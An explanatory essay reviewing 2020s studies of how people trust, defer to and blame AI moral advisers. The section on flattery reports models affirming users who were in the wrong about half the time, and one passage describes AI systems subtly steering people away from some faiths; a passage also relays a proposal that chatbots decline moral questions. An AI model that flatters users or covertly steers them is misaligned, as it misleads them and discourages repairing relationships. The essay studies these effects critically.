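People's willingness to take moral advice from AI depends partly on whether they have seen the advice. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared Kwame Anthony Appiah's published answers to 20 dilemmas from "The Ethicist" with answers from GPT-4, which was given one of his replies as a guide to his style. In a pilot study, 187 people compared the two answers without knowing the sources and found GPT-4's more useful 57% of the time. Eleven academics and members of the clergy also made these comparisons and chose GPT-4's answer 55.5% of the time, but the group was too small to establish a preference.

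The main experiment divided 642 people into three groups.

| What participants saw | Choices in favour of AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 27.4% |
| The dilemma and both answers, with their sources | 46.8% |
| The dilemma and both answers, without their sources | 53.7% |

Meincke and colleagues asked the groups different questions. People who saw only the dilemma said whose advice they would prefer to receive, while people who saw both answers said which was more useful. Someone could find the chatbot's answer more useful and still want to hear from a human being, so the difference between these groups doesn't by itself show that seeing good advice from AI removed people's prejudice against it. The researchers acknowledge this problem. It doesn't affect the comparison between the groups that saw both answers, where naming the sources lowered the share of people who chose AI's answer by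 about 7 percentage points.

Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* reports that Appiah attributes the results to the AI's persuasiveness and to the "cultural average" it found through training. If he is right, readers may like GPT-4's advice because it is close to what most of them already think, which doesn't make it correct. In four of the dilemmas, people favoured AI less after seeing the answers. These dilemmas tended to be less emotional, such as whether to move someone's unattended beach gear, and Appiah's advice was more definite than GPT-4's.

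All of these results are stated preferences. Participants imagined themselves in a newspaper reader's position, and none had to live with the consequences of the advice.

### Why people follow advisers they distrust

*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones. They still tended to move their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it appealed to duties instead of the best overall outcome.

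*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) investigates why this happens, using everyday conflicts between self-interest and concern for others. In one, a person agrees to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns that it could sell for $300 online. In the first study, 189 people in Britain read selfish or generous advice attributed to either ChatGPT or a human philosopher, though GPT-4o had written all of it. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, but the two advisers were equally persuasive. On a 100-point scale, people who read selfish advice gave answers roughly 13 to 15 points more selfish than people who read generous advice.

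In the second study, 490 people judged the adviser's quality for themselves. They answered a dilemma, then asked a system called AdviceAI their own questions. It gave half of them sensible advice and the other half absurd advice. For example, it told one person whose teammates weren't doing their share to try daily interpretive dance and buy potted plants. Participants rated the absurd version far lower. AdviceAI then advised them on the original dilemma. The study's estimates imply that selfish advice moved people's answers about 17.6 points towards the selfish option, whether AdviceAI's earlier advice had been sensible or absurd.

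In the third study, 663 people received selfish advice with plausible reasons, no reasons or ridiculous ones, such as a prediction by fortune-telling squirrels. Advice without reasons moved answers 6.9 points towards the selfish option, and plausible reasons did not make it significantly more persuasive. Advice with ridiculous reasons moved answers 6.9 points away from the selfish option. *Justification optional* reports an experiment in which 1,269 people also accepted advice with reasons no more readily than advice without them, whether they thought it came from a chatbot or a human.

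Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to moral advice as long as it seems good enough. This worries them because someone who defers doesn't come to understand why an act is right or wrong. The evidence that advice influences people is stronger than the evidence that they defer to it. The version "without reasons" restated the dilemma, including the main reason to break the promise, which is that the online buyer would pay $100 more. Some participants may therefore have changed their minds by weighing that reason again rather than by deferring.

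In a study of unethical advice summarised by Rotterdam School of Management, people who knew that the advice came from AI behaved no differently from people who did not know. Labelling advice as AI-generated can therefore make people think less of the adviser without making them less likely to follow the advice.

### Religious people and moral advice from chatbots

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered surveys of 348 and 347 Americans. The more religious participants were, the more often they tended to ask chatbots for moral advice, even though they had scripture and clergy to consult. Participants reported how often they asked, from never to at least once a day. In the two surveys, this frequency correlated at 0.21 and 0.27 with how religious they considered themselves, and at 0.31 and 0.33 with how often they prayed and attended services.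 Even the strongest correlation corresponds to only about 11% of the variation in how often people sought the advice.

The main explanation seems to be that religious people seek more moral advice in general. When the researchers examined each possible explanation separately, the habit of consulting non-religious sources other than AI accounted for 81% of the link with religious practice in the first survey and 66% in the second. Seeing chatbots as trusted moral authorities also helped explain the link. In the second survey, seeing chatbots as human-like made no significant difference once the researchers took the other explanations into account.

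These figures may overstate the connection. Participants used the same scale to report how often they prayed, asked other people for advice and asked chatbots. Someone who tends to choose high numbers would appear to do all three often.

*God or the machine* (2026), based on surveys of 1,021 Chileans and 411 religious Americans, reports that the more religious people were, the more negative their attitudes towards AI. But a person can regard AI as a threat to society and still ask it for moral advice, such as whether to forgive a cousin. *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, describes experiments that offer evidence about cause. Participants who were prompted to think about God, for example by religious music in a dental clinic's waiting room, relied more on AI recommendations. However, the recommendations concerned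 matters such as dental treatments and financial products, not right and wrong.

Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) describes three studies which found that AI systems often leave religion out of answers where Americans expect it, and subtly steer people who ask about conversion towards some faiths and away from others. Users may find such omissions harder to notice and object to than bad advice, for example when a chatbot discusses forgiveness without mentioning what their own tradition teaches about it.

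### Flattery in personal conflicts

Suppose the user has already lied for his brother, and the wife has found out and is furious. He asks a chatbot whether he did anything wrong, and it replies that he was being loyal and has nothing to apologise for. Researchers call this sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with users or flattery of them.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how common sycophancy is in 11 models. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that all of these people were in the wrong, but the models affirmed their actions 51% of the time, on average. Companies have since replaced many of these models.

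The researchers then ran two preregistered experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict like those on the forum and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the forum's verdict. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a flattering or non-flattering chatbot. The table shows how the flattered participants differed from the others on scales from 1 to 7.

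| What participants rated | Imagined conflict | Their own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right they had been | 2.04 points higher (62%) | 1.04 points higher (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 1.45 points lower (28%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |

Repairing the relationship included apologising, putting things right and changing one's behaviour. The flattering chatbots mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain the result. In the example, the chatbot would say a lot about loyalty but little about the user's sister-in-law.

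Both experiments compared flattering AI replies with candid ones, so they can't show how much of the difference arose because flattery made people stubborn and how much because candour made them more willing to apologise. They also measured intentions immediately afterwards, not whether anyone made amends.

Participants rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. The version of the research that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* included three experiments with 2,405 people in total and reached the same conclusion. Training on users' ratings can therefore reward replies that make people less willing to apologise.

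### Whom people blame

If the chatbot's advice turns out badly, the user could blame the chatbot, the company that made it or himself. A study summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute compared reactions to human and AI expert advisers in different countries. Participants from OECD countries, which are mostly wealthy democracies, were relatively unwilling to hold an AI adviser, its programmer or its producer responsible. Participants from India assigned a high level of responsibility to all three. Both groups also accepted a high level of responsibility themselves. People can blame an AI without blaming its makers any less.

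Sometimes people blame a company less because its system doesn't seem like a moral agent. In 2023, the psychologist Yochanan Bigman and colleagues published eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did, and less likely to hold the company responsible. The researchers attributed this to people thinking the algorithm had no prejudiced motive. If they are right, a company could protect itself further by convincing the public that its system is only a machine.

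Blame can also fall on the human closest to the machine. In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues reported that people blamed a human driver more than an automated car when the two shared control and both made mistakes. After one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

Making a human responsible for checking an AI system gives people someone to blame, but it may not prevent the harm. *AI-Powered Moral Advisors* (Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel, 2023) calls the human in the loop "a placebo rather than a panacea" and summarises research in which users took advantage of a bot's failures instead of correcting them.

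### Whether calling a system a moral agent shields its makers

Companies have a motive to blame their machines for mistakes. Air Canada's website chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong information about applying for a reduced fare. A Canadian tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay the passenger.

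Pope Leo XIV made a broader version of this objection in remarks to AI scientists in 2026. According to Catholic World News's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026), he warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, and said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight.

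His warning concerns legal status, which matters more here than users' impressions. The danger is that a company could hide behind an automated legal person with no money, as Bryson described. This could happen even if every user thought of the system as a mere tool, and a user who sees a chatbot as a moral agent can still sue its developer.

There is weaker support for the psychological version of the claim, that people blame a system's makers less when they see the system as a moral agent. The Indian participants blamed both the AI and the people behind it, and Bigman's explanation suggests the opposite of the claim. A convincing apology from a chatbot might still make customers less angry with the company. To test this, researchers would need to vary how much the same system seems like a moral agent, then measure what people demand from its makers.

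### Whether systems should seem less human

Some researchers want developers to make AI systems seem less human or less like moral authorities. Freire and colleagues recommend describing current systems by their demonstrated capacities. They use the term "agentic tool" for a system that can act with some autonomy but is not presumed to have human-like intentions or moral responsibility. Designers could also leave out the human-like cues that Freire and colleagues say are added deliberately, such as names, voices, emotional language and speaking in the first person. Krügel and colleagues go further and argue that chatbots should decline questions that require a moral stance, or ideally give the arguments on both sides with a caveat. Because a chatbot may fail to recognise everyday dilemmas, they also recommend teaching users to ask for opposing arguments.

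The case for convincing moral conduct is that people need advice and often have nobody good to ask. Meincke and colleagues point out that a newspaper column can answer only a few of its readers, while a chatbot could give personal advice to anyone. The flattery experiments also offer some support, because people were more willing to repair a relationship after talking to the candid chatbot than after talking to the flattering one. If the man who lied for his brother apologises to his sister-in-law because a chatbot described how the lie looked to her, both of them may be better off.

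Most of the evidence suggests that appearance matters less to a chatbot's influence than either side might expect. The Decoder reports that neither a machine-like tone nor telling participants that a reply came from AI reduced the effects of flattery in Cheng's experiments. Labels also made little difference to judgements in Krügel's experiment, or to behaviour in the study from Rotterdam. A warm manner doesn't reliably win trust either. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Chinese study in which trust depended on how well a chatbot's style suited the seriousness of the situation and the choice it made. That study, like most of the others, involved one brief conversation, and a human-like manner may matter more to someone who has regularly confided in the same chatbot for a year.

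Labels are still worth having because people are entitled to know whether they are talking to a machine, but they shouldn't be a developer's main protection against bad moral influence. There is better evidence for changing what the chatbot says. It could mention the other person's point of view, tell users when they seem to be in the wrong, and give the best argument against its own advice. This is commercially difficult because the participants who were told they were right were also the ones who most wanted to come back.
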